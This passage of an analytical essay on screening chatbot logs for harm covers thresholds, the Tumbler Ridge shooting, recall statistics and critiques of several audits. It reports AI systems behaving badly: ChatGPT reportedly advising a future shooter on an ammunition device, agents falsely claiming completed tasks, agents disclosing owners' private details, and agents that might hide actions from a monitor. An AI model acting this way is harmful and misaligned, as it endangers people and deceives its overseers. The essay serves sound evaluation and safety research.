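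Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day, so mistakes are common in absolute terms. Appeals can't show how many harmful users it failed to ban, or how many harmless people had their conversations read before a reviewer dismissed the flag. Those harmless people have nothing to appeal and may never learn that someone read their conversations.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. It also lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. It gives no totals for bans, appeals or referrals to the police, so readers can't estimate even roughly how often OpenAI reverses its decisions.

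A match to a known child sexual abuse image is an example of a near-certain flag. Software computes a digital fingerprint, called a hash, for each file and compares it with the fingerprints of known images. Hash matching produced 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but it can only find images already catalogued. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that looks for new material, and Anthropic would have missed those cases if it had relied on matches alone.

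### When researchers prefer to miss errors

Precision can also matter more than recall in research. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents that operate phones can recover from mistakes. They took recordings of agents failing at a task, restored the phone to its state at the first mistake, and had other agents continue from there. This required knowing exactly where the first mistake was.

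The researchers used Google's Gemini Flash 3.0 in two passes on 312 of these recordings. A detector proposed steps that might be mistakes, and a verifier checked each against the screen that followed. The earliest step the verifier confirmed became the starting point. They favoured precision over recall because a wrong label would start every later experiment from the wrong place. On recordings that people had also labelled, 90.8% of the software's labels were correct. At that rate, about 29 of the 312 would have the wrong starting point.

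The researchers could tolerate missed mistakes because they needed a few hundred good examples, not every failure. If the software found no mistake in a recording, they could use another. But if the software misses the first mistake in a recording and finds a later one, it wrongly labels the later one as the first.

Misses can also make the collected cases unrepresentative. In recordings of a Gemini Flash agent, people labelled 4 of 22 first mistakes as "stagnation", in which the agent repeats an action that has already failed. In another set, software labelled 55 of the same agent's 72 first mistakes as stagnation. A strict verifier may favour mistakes that are obvious on the screen, but the difference may have other causes, because the two sets contain different recordings and the software also assigned its own categories. A company that studied only near-certain flags could similarly learn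 mostly about users who state their intentions outright.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most serious objection to acting only on near-certain flags comes from a case in which OpenAI found the user and decided not to call the police. In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

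Reviewers had to decide whether Van Rootselaar had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

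On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account. The company had a system for finding banned users who return, but it had missed her.

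The first pass worked in June 2025, eight months before the attack. It picked out the account from a service with hundreds of millions of users, and people read the conversations. OpenAI didn't report her because the case didn't meet its threshold for telling the police, so a more sensitive screen wouldn't have changed the decision. Separately, OpenAI failed to detect her second account. The ban may have made that failure more serious, since it closed the one account that OpenAI knew to be worrying and left the company unaware of where she had gone.

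O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

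The letter doesn't give the number of other accounts that the company would refer under the new criteria. A company can always rewrite a rule after a disaster so that it would have caught that one case. To judge the new rule, outsiders would also need to know how many harmless people would be reported under it. A police report in June also might not have prevented an attack the following February.

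Even so, the rule for weighing mistakes can favor reporting a user who probably won't attack anyone. Suppose that an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and that a report would let police prevent one attack in ten. A correct report then does, on average, 100 times as much good as a false one does harm, so the company should report anyone with more than about a 1% chance of carrying out an attack. Requiring near-certainty would be far too strict, even though a police visit is one of the worst consequences a harmless user could face.

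Someone who favors acting only on near-certain flags could reply that a 1% threshold might mean reporting about a hundred harmless people for every attacker. Attackers are so rare that even a disturbing conversation may imply a much smaller chance than 1%. Police who receive many reports about harmless people may also take each report less seriously, which would make reporting less useful. The strength of this objection depends on how often people who write such things go on to attack someone, which we can't learn from a transcript alone.

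### Lawsuits and a proposed law

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Families of seven victims sued OpenAI that month, and people who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints on 2 September. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Eby attributed the new cases to OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation.

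The new complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that the team's head had no part in the decision and that public relations didn't influence it. Changing the written threshold won't be enough if the allegations are true, because the people applying it could still overrule the reviewers. If OpenAI's account is right, the threshold its reviewers followed was too strict.

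Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits. The provincial government has since joined those suing the company. On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered that Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited a US law that prohibits disclosing electronic communications. The judge ruled that the company had not shown that this law applies to ChatGPT.

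The judge described ChatGPT's own replies as a central issue. The magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed and later advised her on improving it. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had a reason to correct the model regardless of how dangerous it thought she was.

Canada may soon regulate when companies contact the police. Under Bill C-34, a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP about signs that someone will kill or seriously harm another person. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* explains that a chatbot service would also have to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt others, and direct the user to human help. The bill would not require companies to monitor proactively for all harmful content.

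The bill isn't yet law. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left on 5 December 2026 and would turn to amendments in the new year. Critics fear that the bill will encourage too many false alarms. Neilson, in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that AI companies will err on the side of caution and compromise users' privacy and freedom of expression. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports a related worry from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, that platforms will suppress lawful expression to avoid fines. If a company could be fined for missing a threat but not for reporting a harmless user, it would have a reason to set its reporting threshold too low.

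### A threshold for each consequence

A company can run one broad first pass and then set a different standard of evidence for each consequence of a flag, as OpenAI's process already does to some extent.

| Consequence | Main cost of a false flag | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A model uses the transcript to study or correct the chatbot's behaviour | Small, if no person reads it | A plausible sign of harm |
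| The chatbot offers a helpline | An unwanted interruption | A plausible sign of distress or danger |
| A person reads the conversation | Loss of privacy | Enough to justify the intrusion |
| The company closes the account | Loss of the service, at least until an appeal succeeds | Strong evidence of a serious violation |
| The company tells the police | Loss of privacy and possibly a police visit | A credible risk of serious violence, even if an attack is far from certain |

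In Case B, the company could have a model do the second pass and have people read only the 1,355 transcripts still flagged afterward. They would read about 500 harmless conversations instead of 49,950, but they would never see 95 of the harmful transcripts that the first pass caught.

A ban depends on what the user has already done, which the transcript may show clearly, while a police report depends on what the user may do later. A reviewer can be sure that someone broke the rules and still doubt that they will hurt anyone, so a company needs separate criteria for the two decisions as well as separate thresholds.

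Separate thresholds won't satisfy people who object to any software scanning of private conversations. But a company that does scan them has good reason to keep the first pass broad and apply the stricter threshold later. OpenAI could reconsider its decision about the June 2025 account because its screen had found the account and people had reviewed it, which would not have happened if a stricter screen had discarded those conversations.

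## Can the misses of a first pass be counted?

Screening a whole log broadly makes sense only if the screen keeps nearly all the harmful transcripts. A company that wants to claim this has to estimate how many the screen missed.

The obvious way to count the misses is to read a control sample of the discarded items. This is often practical in systematic reviews, but harm in conversation logs is so much rarer than relevant studies are in a review that the same assurance takes far more reading.

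### How large a control sample has to be

Suppose a team reads *n* randomly chosen discards and finds nothing harmful. If a share *q* of all the discards were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*qn*) when *q* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *qn* reaches about 3. The team can therefore be 95% confident that elusion is no higher than 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without that complication can rule out only a risk above 1%.

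A claim about recall also requires the number of harmful items the screen kept, *T*, and the number of items it discarded, *D*. For a recall of 90%, the steps are:

1. If recall is at least 90%, the screen missed at most one harmful item for every nine it kept, or *T*/9.
2. Elusion is then at most *T*/(9*D*).
3. By the rule of three, 3/*n* must be no larger than this, so *n* must be at least 27 × *D*/*T*.

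| | Case A (abstracts) | Case B (transcripts) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant or harmful items kept | 95 | 950 |
| Items discarded | 3,925 | 949,100 |
| Most misses allowed at 90% recall | 10 | 105 |
| Highest elusion allowed | 0.27% | 0.011% |
| Control sample needed, if it contains no misses | about 1,100 | about 27,000 |

At 20 items an hour, one person could read the control sample for Case A in a week and a half, but the sample for Case B would take about eight months. Case B needs a larger sample because its screen discards about 1,000 transcripts for each harmful one it keeps, whereas the screen in Case A discards about 41 abstracts for each relevant one. A log ten times as large with the same share of harm would need a sample of the same size.

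The rule of three slightly overstates how many abstracts must be read in Case A, because 1,100 is a large part of the pool. The hypergeometric test that reviewers use to decide when to stop reading accounts for this and requires about 940. In Case B the difference is negligible.

Even a good screen would usually fail this test. The screen in Case B has a true recall of 95%, so its discards include 50 harmful transcripts. A sample of 27,000 discards would contain 1.4 of them on average, and about three samples in four would contain at least one. A team that found one miss would have needed a sample of about 43,000, rather than 27,000, to claim 90% recall with 95% confidence. For an 80% chance of confirming that this screen has at least 90% recall, a team would have to plan to read about 150,000 discards and accept up to ten misses.

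Supporting a more modest claim of 80% recall requires checking fewer discards. Reviewers would need to check 12 × *D*/*T* discards, or about 12,000 in Case B, and find no misses. The screen would pass this test about half the time.

These calculations assume that the readers recognise every harmful transcript in the sample. If they recognise only 80%, the sample has to be a quarter larger. An LLM judge could read the sample instead, and people could check the roughly 27 false alarms expected at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But the judge may miss the same transcripts as the screen, and the sample would then make the screen look better than it is.

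### Small samples flatter the screen

Many teams report a single estimate of recall without a confidence interval. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, explains why this is risky when relevant documents are rare among the discards. In one example, a search returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 others among the 100,000 documents it didn't return, so recall is 25%. The team reads a sample of 100 documents from each group. Over repeated samples, its estimate of recall averages 31%, and about one time in twenty it finds no relevant documents among the unreturned ones and estimates recall at 100%.

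Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own search have a reason to keep the sample small, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain a miss. Reporting an interval removes that reason, because a small sample gives a wide interval even when it contains no misses.

Webber suggests dividing the discards into groups by how likely they are to be relevant, and sampling the likelier groups more heavily. This makes an estimate more precise, but it helps little in counting misses that the screen scored as harmless. In Case B, the weighted sample of 10,000 measures prevalence efficiently but includes only 5,000 of the 950,000 low-scoring transcripts. Even if none of those 5,000 were harmful, the rest could include up to 570 harmful transcripts, and the screen's recall could be as low as 62%.

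### Concealed controls in HealthBench-Psych

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a well-designed control sample, though on easier material than conversation logs. The researchers wanted to find the mental health conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's test set of 5,000 invented conversations about health. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort the set, and it labelled 378 conversations relevant and 263 borderline, and discarded 4,359. They told the model to choose the less inclusive label when unsure between two, whereas systematic reviewers lean towards inclusion.

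Three clinicians then read all 641 conversations that the model had kept, along with 150 randomly chosen discards. The researchers mixed the two groups in random order and hid the model's labels, so the clinicians could not reject a conversation because the model had. A conversation counted as relevant if at least two clinicians accepted it. By that rule, 587 of the 641 kept conversations were relevant, a precision of 92%, as were 9 of the 150 discards.

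The researchers had decided in advance to search again if the clinicians accepted more than 5% of the controls. They found several types among the nine misses, including questions about drug overdoses, physical complaints from people who also said they were anxious, and conversations in languages other than English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the 4,209 remaining discards for these types and proposed 81 conversations, of which the clinicians accepted 14. They also accepted 1 of 25 new controls (4%), which was below the limit, so the search ended. The final set has 610 conversations (587 + 9 + 14), so it apparently leaves out the last accepted control.

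Multiplying each control rate by the number of conversations still excluded gives the implied misses. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals that account only for random sampling error.

| | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Controls accepted | 9 of 150 | 1 of 25 |
| Elusion | 6.0% (2.8% to 11.1%) | 4.0% (0.1% to 20.4%) |
| Conversations still excluded | 4,359 | 4,128 |
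| Implied misses | 262 (121 to 483) | 165 (4 to 840) |
| Conversations found | 587 | 610 |
| Implied recall | 69% (55% to 83%) | 79% (42% to 99%) |

The second control sample was too small to justify ending the search. With 25 controls, one acceptance is 4% and two are 8%, so the search would end if the clinicians accepted no more than one. If elusion had still been 6%, that would have happened about 55% of the time. At 10%, it would have happened about 27% of the time.

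The first sample also suggests that the second search did not recover most of the misses. At an elusion of 6%, about 250 of the 4,209 conversations were relevant, or about 117 at the lower end of the interval, and the search recovered 14. The researchers designed it mainly to find types of miss they had learned from nine examples, and its instructions warned against recovering too much.

A larger sample wouldn't have fixed the rule, because a 5% limit on elusion doesn't ensure any particular recall. Here it would allow 218 misses, or a recall of 73%. To ensure a recall of 90%, the limit would have to be 1.5%, and the clinicians would have to read about 200 controls and accept none. In Case B, a screen that discarded every transcript would have an elusion of 0.1%, so it would pass the 5% limit with a recall of zero.

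Flathers and colleagues acknowledge that roughly 6% of the excluded conversations may concern mental health "by liberal clinician standards". One clinician was noticeably more lenient than the others in the second round, so a stricter panel might have counted fewer misses. The misses may also matter little for the researchers' comparison of 20 models. The models ranked the same with or without the 14 recovered conversations, but 14 are too few to show whether adding another 165 would change the ranking.

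About 12% of these conversations concerned mental health, so 200 controls could have been enough. That many would not be enough for a log in which only one transcript in a thousand is harmful.

### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for people seeking psychological support. The users had agreed to share their conversations. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the others work at universities.

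Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The first is a classifier that reads users' messages in two passes. A fast model tuned for recall flags messages, and a slower language model tuned for precision checks the flagged ones. If the slower model confirms a risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources. The second safeguard is the chatbot, which can recommend a crisis line. The audit looked for sessions in which a user was at risk and neither safeguard offered help.

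To find the classifier's misses, the researchers ran an LLM judge four times on each session. Clinical psychologists then read the sessions that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not. For the second batch, the researchers raised the number of judge votes a session needed before a psychologist would read it.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
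| Judge's votes needed | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Sessions flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources offered | 3 | 0 |

The psychologists confirmed 80 sessions that the classifier had missed, and Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One user, for example, had agreed on a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm, which Ash recognised but the classifier didn't. The other three sessions involved self-harm without signs of suicidal intent. In one, the user typed only the letters "SH" in a final message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user's urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources.

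Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 sessions that the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those sessions, so the safeguards could not have failed in them. Rates with other denominators are easier to interpret.

| Denominator | Failure rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 sessions | 0.015% | How often an average session ended in a known failure |
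| 800 sessions flagged by the judge | 0.38% | A mixture of sessions with and without risk |
| 536 flagged sessions, leaving out the 264 without risk | 0.56% | How often both safeguards failed a user whom the judge had identified as at risk |
| 80 confirmed sessions that the classifier missed | 3.75% | How often the chatbot also failed when the classifier had |

The 0.56% is calculated as if all 456 sessions caught by the classifier involved a real risk, which the psychologists didn't check. If some were false alarms, the rate would be higher. In another version of the paper, Stamatis and colleagues define the failure rate as a share of the sessions that clinicians confirmed, but still divide by 800. Dividing by the 80 confirmed sessions gives 3.75%, with a confidence interval from about 0.8% to 10.6%.

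By the same numbers, the classifier's recall was at most 85% (456 of 536) on the risky sessions that the judge found. This is the figure to compare with the recall of other screens, and it makes the classifier look much worse than the 0.38% does.

None of these rates covers the 19,200 sessions that the judge didn't flag, because nobody read a sample of them. If psychologists had read 1,000 at random and found no failures, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 58 failures among all the unflagged sessions, compared with the three reported. To lower that limit to ten, they would have had to read about 5,800 sessions and found no failures.

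Requiring more votes made the December result harder to interpret. Psychologists confirmed a risk in 16% of the sessions they read from September and 51% of those from December, so the stricter rule saved them a lot of work. But they didn't read any December sessions with only one or two votes. Sessions caught by both the judge and the classifier also fell from 300 to 156. Unless users brought up self-harm much less often in December, the stricter rule was excluding real cases. December's zero failures may therefore reflect a less sensitive search.

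The judge was also not independent of the classifier. Its instructions said that the classifier had not flagged the session, although an earlier passage left this open. The instructions described false positives as "deeply harmful" but also stressed the danger of missing someone at risk. Being told that the classifier had found nothing might make the judge less likely to flag a subtle case.

When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on side effects, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied, and for how long. Stamatis and colleagues report no cases of suicide risk without crisis resources in 20,000 sessions. The sample is large, but nobody counted the cases their judge missed, so we don't know how thorough the search was.

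The count of three failures is a lower bound, and so is the corresponding 0.015% of all sessions. The researchers also call 0.38%, the share of risky sessions in which both safeguards failed, a lower bound. But that share could rise or fall, since the unread sessions may include many risky ones in which Ash responded well.

The percentage has since been repeated without much of this detail. In *Chatbot Safety*, Insel (2026), a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, gives 3 of 800 as the share of "false negatives" and calls the data reassuring, but adds that the judge may have missed some cases.

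### Elusion reported as a false negative rate

Another common mistake is to report the elusion measured in a control sample as a false negative rate, which is the share of all harmful items that the screen missed.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, studied how often AI agents reveal personal information about their owners, such as an illness or a debt, on Moltbook, a social network where agents write the posts. Claude Haiku screened 44,588 posts and flagged 6,220 with high confidence and 3,381 with medium confidence. Two of the researchers then read 361 of the 33,480 posts it had classed as harmless and found six that revealed such information. They report this as a false negative rate of 1.7%.

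That is the elusion. The researchers also checked samples of the flagged posts, so the false negative rate follows from their own figures:

1. Six misses in 361 posts imply about 556 among the 33,480.
2. About 88% of the high-confidence flags were correct, or 5,476 posts, and about 59% of the medium-confidence flags, or 1,992.
3. The collection therefore contained about 8,024 revealing posts, of which the screen missed 556, or 7%.

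The actual false negative rate is thus about four times the reported one. Because the control sample contained only six misses, the actual rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%. The gap is larger for the published results, because Luo and colleagues kept only the high-confidence flags in their main analysis. Those flags covered 5,476 of the 8,024 revealing posts, so the analysis missed about 32% of them.

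The error doesn't undermine the study's conclusion that such disclosures are common. The researchers chose the stricter threshold to avoid exaggerating the problem, and the corrected figures suggest that about 18% of posts reveal something, not the reported 14%. But someone who reused the screen to warn the owners might believe it missed one revealing post in 60, when it missed about one in three at the published threshold.

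The researchers also drew the wrong conclusion about sample size. An informal check had turned up very few misses, so they decided they didn't need to read 600 or more unflagged posts. But the rarer misses are, the more posts it takes to estimate their number.

### Comparing the screen with a second source

A team can avoid reading thousands of harmless discards if it has another source of harmful transcripts, such as user complaints. Suppose users report 40 transcripts in Case B that turn out to be harmful, and the screen had flagged 38 of them. If the reports are independent of the screen, the screen's recall is about 95%. Since the screen flagged 950 harmful transcripts, the log contains about 950 ÷ 0.95, or 1,000, and the screen missed about 50.

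In general, if one source finds *n*₁ harmful transcripts, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Chao's estimator applies similar reasoning to more than two sources.

If there were 30 independent reports and the screen had flagged them all, that would support a recall of 90% as strongly as finding no misses in 27,000 randomly chosen discards. The 40 reports in the example give a confidence interval for recall of 83% to 99%.

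However, users and screens both tend to catch blatant harm. Suppose that half of the 1,000 harmful transcripts are blatant and half are subtle, and that the screen catches 98% of the blatant ones and 50% of the subtle ones, so its true recall is 74%. If users report 8% of the blatant cases but only 1% of the subtle ones, the team receives 45 reports, of which the screen had flagged about 42. The team would therefore estimate recall at 93%. More reports of the same kind would narrow the interval around this estimate without correcting the error.

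The bias can also go the other way. If users complain mainly when the company has failed to act, the screen's misses will be overrepresented in their reports, and its recall will seem lower than it is.

OpenAI has made a partial comparison of this kind for the monitor it runs on its employees' coding agents. When the company described the system in 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking. It read nearly all of the agents' internal traffic, including their reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious flags. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as behaviour they hadn't reported.

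The strength of this evidence about recall depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported ten incidents and the monitor had flagged all of them, we could rule out only a recall below about 74%. With 60 incidents, we could rule out a recall below about 95%. These figures would apply only to misbehaviour that employees notice, such as an agent deleting files they needed. Employees and the monitor might both miss an agent that concealed its actions well. The monitor might still detect a plan in the agent's reasoning, but we can't test this with employee reports.

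The Ash audit could have used the same method, since it had a judge and a classifier. The researchers report how many of the judge's flagged sessions the classifier had caught. To estimate the judge's recall, they would also need the number of risky sessions that the classifier caught and the judge missed. Even with that number, the estimate would probably be too high, because both have trouble detecting indirect language.

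### What each design can claim

A team that screens broadly can always report the number of harmful transcripts it has confirmed as a minimum. To claim high recall, it needs either a good independent source or a large control sample read by people. The 12% loss that Sharma and colleagues found in their screen of Claude.ai conversations doesn't meet this standard, because they measured it against another model's ratings.

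Such a team could reply that its misses hardly matter if they resemble the cases it found. *FOMO* (2021) makes this argument about legal document review. Suppose lawyers have found 100,000 relevant documents, none of which mentions a certain topic. By the rule of three, the topic appears in at most about 0.003% of relevant documents. At 80% recall, the search missed 25,000 relevant documents, and if the topic is at that upper limit, the chance that at least one of them covers it is about 53%. There is only a 5% chance that such a topic would be absent from the first 100,000, so the chance that it is absent there but present among the missed documents is 2.6%. At 60% recall, that chance is still only 4.3%.

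The calculation works if the search misses documents at random, but misses can follow a pattern. Blair and Maron's lawyers missed documents because people had described an accident in unexpected words, and the misses in HealthBench-Psych also fell into recognisable types. A screen that overlooks most conversations in one language could miss an entire kind of harm. The argument also concerns information, which one document can supply as well as another. But if each transcript belongs to a different person in danger, finding similar cases doesn't help the people the screen missed.

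A team that samples from the whole log doesn't have to estimate a screen's misses, because no screen has removed conversations before sampling. If its labels are accurate, it can estimate prevalence with a known margin of error. A team that acts only on near-certain flags can defend each action by the precision of its flags alone. But to claim that its bans deal with most of the harm, it also needs to know its recall.

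One measurement could test all of these claims. In Case B, people could read 100,000 random transcripts from the whole log without knowing which ones any screen had flagged. They would find about 100 harmful ones. If the broad screen had kept 95 of them, its recall would be between 89% and 98%. If a strict screen had flagged 30, its recall would be between 21% and 40%. The reading would also give the prevalence. At 20 transcripts an hour, ten people could finish in about three months.

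The team should fix the sample size in advance and add some known harmful transcripts to check how many the readers recognise. It should publish the number of harmful transcripts the screen kept, the number of transcripts it discarded, the sample size and the number of misses found, so that others can calculate recall and its interval. Neither the Ash audit nor the Claude.ai study included such a check.

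Even a random sample of 100,000 conversations may include no cases of the rarest harms. A company can test its screen on examples it has written and compare its flags with outside reports, but no random sample it can afford will let it estimate what share of the real cases of these harms the screen has missed.

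## Does a second pass establish that a transcript is harmful?

A prevalence estimate, a control sample and a decision to close an account all depend on someone correctly deciding which transcripts are harmful. Systematic reviewers can trust their second pass more than their first mainly because they have read the full paper by then. If the paper doesn't settle the matter, they can ask for more evidence. *Is oral lichen planus a risk factor for peri-implant diseases?*, a review about dental implants, emailed a study's authors if the full text didn't make clear whether the study was eligible. *Clinical effectiveness of pit and fissure sealants in primary and permanent teeth* also wrote to authors for information missing from their reports.

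The second pass over a log usually uses only the transcript that the first pass read. A more careful reader can correct careless mistakes, for instance by noticing that a threat is a line from the user's screenplay. But rereading can't show facts that aren't in the transcript, such as whether an agent that reported issuing a refund actually did.

### What rereading can't reveal

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied AI agents that handled simulated requests from airline, retail and telecom customers. In 616 cases, the agent told the customer it had completed a task when the database showed it hadn't. Advani had five language models, all now old, read a sample of transcripts and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Each judge's score was the chance that it would find a randomly chosen false claim more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing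 would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to believe agents that sounded confident at the end.

The transcripts did contain clues, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. But training it required cases whose outcomes were known from the database, so the text became useful only after that outside evidence was available.

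*OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of checking whether agents had finished their tasks. A program that inspected the state of the software agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while an LLM judge that read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions agreed on 95. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) applied this kind of inspection to harm. In their example, an agent emails a slide deck to the group its user named. The transcript looks routine, but the group's membership list includes someone outside the company.

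One judge read only the transcript. The other couldn't see the transcript but could inspect the computer environment with read-only tools. Both used the same model and definitions of harm. The table covers the 127 harmful episodes on which both gave a verdict.

| | Environment judge caught the harm | Environment judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge caught the harm | 66 | 10 |
| Transcript judge missed it | 33 | 18 |

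The transcript judge caught 60% of the harms, and the two judges together caught 86%. The extra evidence also raised the number of false alarms on 86 harmless episodes, from 6 with the transcript judge alone to 15 with both.

Judging the environment can't replace judging the transcript either. In eight of the ten cases that only the transcript judge caught, the harm was that the agent had complied with an instruction, without changing the environment. The size of the gain also depends on the harms chosen. Of the 33 harms that only the environment judge caught, 27 came from two sets of tasks in which the researchers varied how the agent caused the harm, for example by having it write a stolen file to a different folder. In the third set, where people had labelled harm by reading transcripts, the transcript judge did slightly better than the environment judge.

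### A census of AI medical scribes

Even with a record of what happened, a second pass may not give a definite answer. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 medical consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. They collected 565 notes. The consultations were recorded, simulated or written for the study, so no note came from live use and no real patient was involved. But the researchers had a source to check each note against, which most logs lack. If a note said that the patient had denied any swelling, a reader could look up what the patient had said.

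The search had three stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 read each note twelve times alongside the transcript of the consultation. Eleven of these passes each looked for one kind of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model dropped the 7,780 candidates that it had rated unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately tried to refute each remaining candidate, using the full note and transcript. If they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

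In the end, 618 findings remained, about one in ten of those that reached the third stage. Different passes had often found the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors. At least one finding remained in 177 notes, or 31.3%.

Some of the errors were serious. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. One scribe replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

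### The instruction can change the count eightfold

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the 618 depended on the reviewers' instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidates, again with the same evidence and settings. The original, strict instruction was to refute a candidate "if at all defensible" or when uncertain. The new, lenient instruction was to keep a candidate if "a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected", even if the error was minor or arguable.

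| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction multiplied the number of verified errors by about eight and a half. Changing the model family nearly doubled that number and doubled the share of notes with an error. Using both models hardly changed the number of verified errors, because GPT-5.4 rejected most of the candidates on which they disagreed.

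The lenient reviewer kept all 134 candidates that the strict panel had kept, plus another 889. The two standards are therefore consistent about which errors are clearest. They differ on how clear and important an error must be to count, and the transcript of the consultation can't settle that.

The same could happen with chatbot logs. If a company rewrote one paragraph of its verification prompt between two reports, the number of confirmed harms could rise several times over even though the chatbot's behavior hadn't changed. The count therefore means little unless the company also publishes the prompt.

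### What the clinicians thought of the refusals

A physician then judged 30 candidates without knowing which ones the panel had verified. The physician accepted 20 of the 21 verified findings, which suggests that the panel's precision was high. The panel had rated the other nine important but rejected them, and the physician judged all nine to be genuine failures too.

The nine were drawn at random from 1,697 such refusals. If the physician was right about them, we can be 95% confident that at least about 72% of those refusals, or about 1,200, were also genuine failures. If so, the strict panel kept at most about a third of the genuine failures it received, which measuring precision alone would not have shown.

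The physician was an author of the study and had designed the method under test, so the researchers also asked an independent clinician to judge 16 other candidates. This clinician accepted all 16, of which 12 were verified findings and 4 were refused ones. Together, the two clinicians rejected only one of 46 items. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the candidates could have been real errors, or that clinicians could tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right because they included no made-up errors that a careful reader ought to reject.

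The question the clinicians were asked also matters. In an earlier test, the same physician read ten refused candidates, each a fact allegedly missing from a note, and said whether the study should have counted them. The physician agreed with eight of the refusals and couldn't judge the other two. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the candidates were different and most came with only part of the note. But someone can reasonably consider an omission a flaw and still think a study of serious errors should leave it out.

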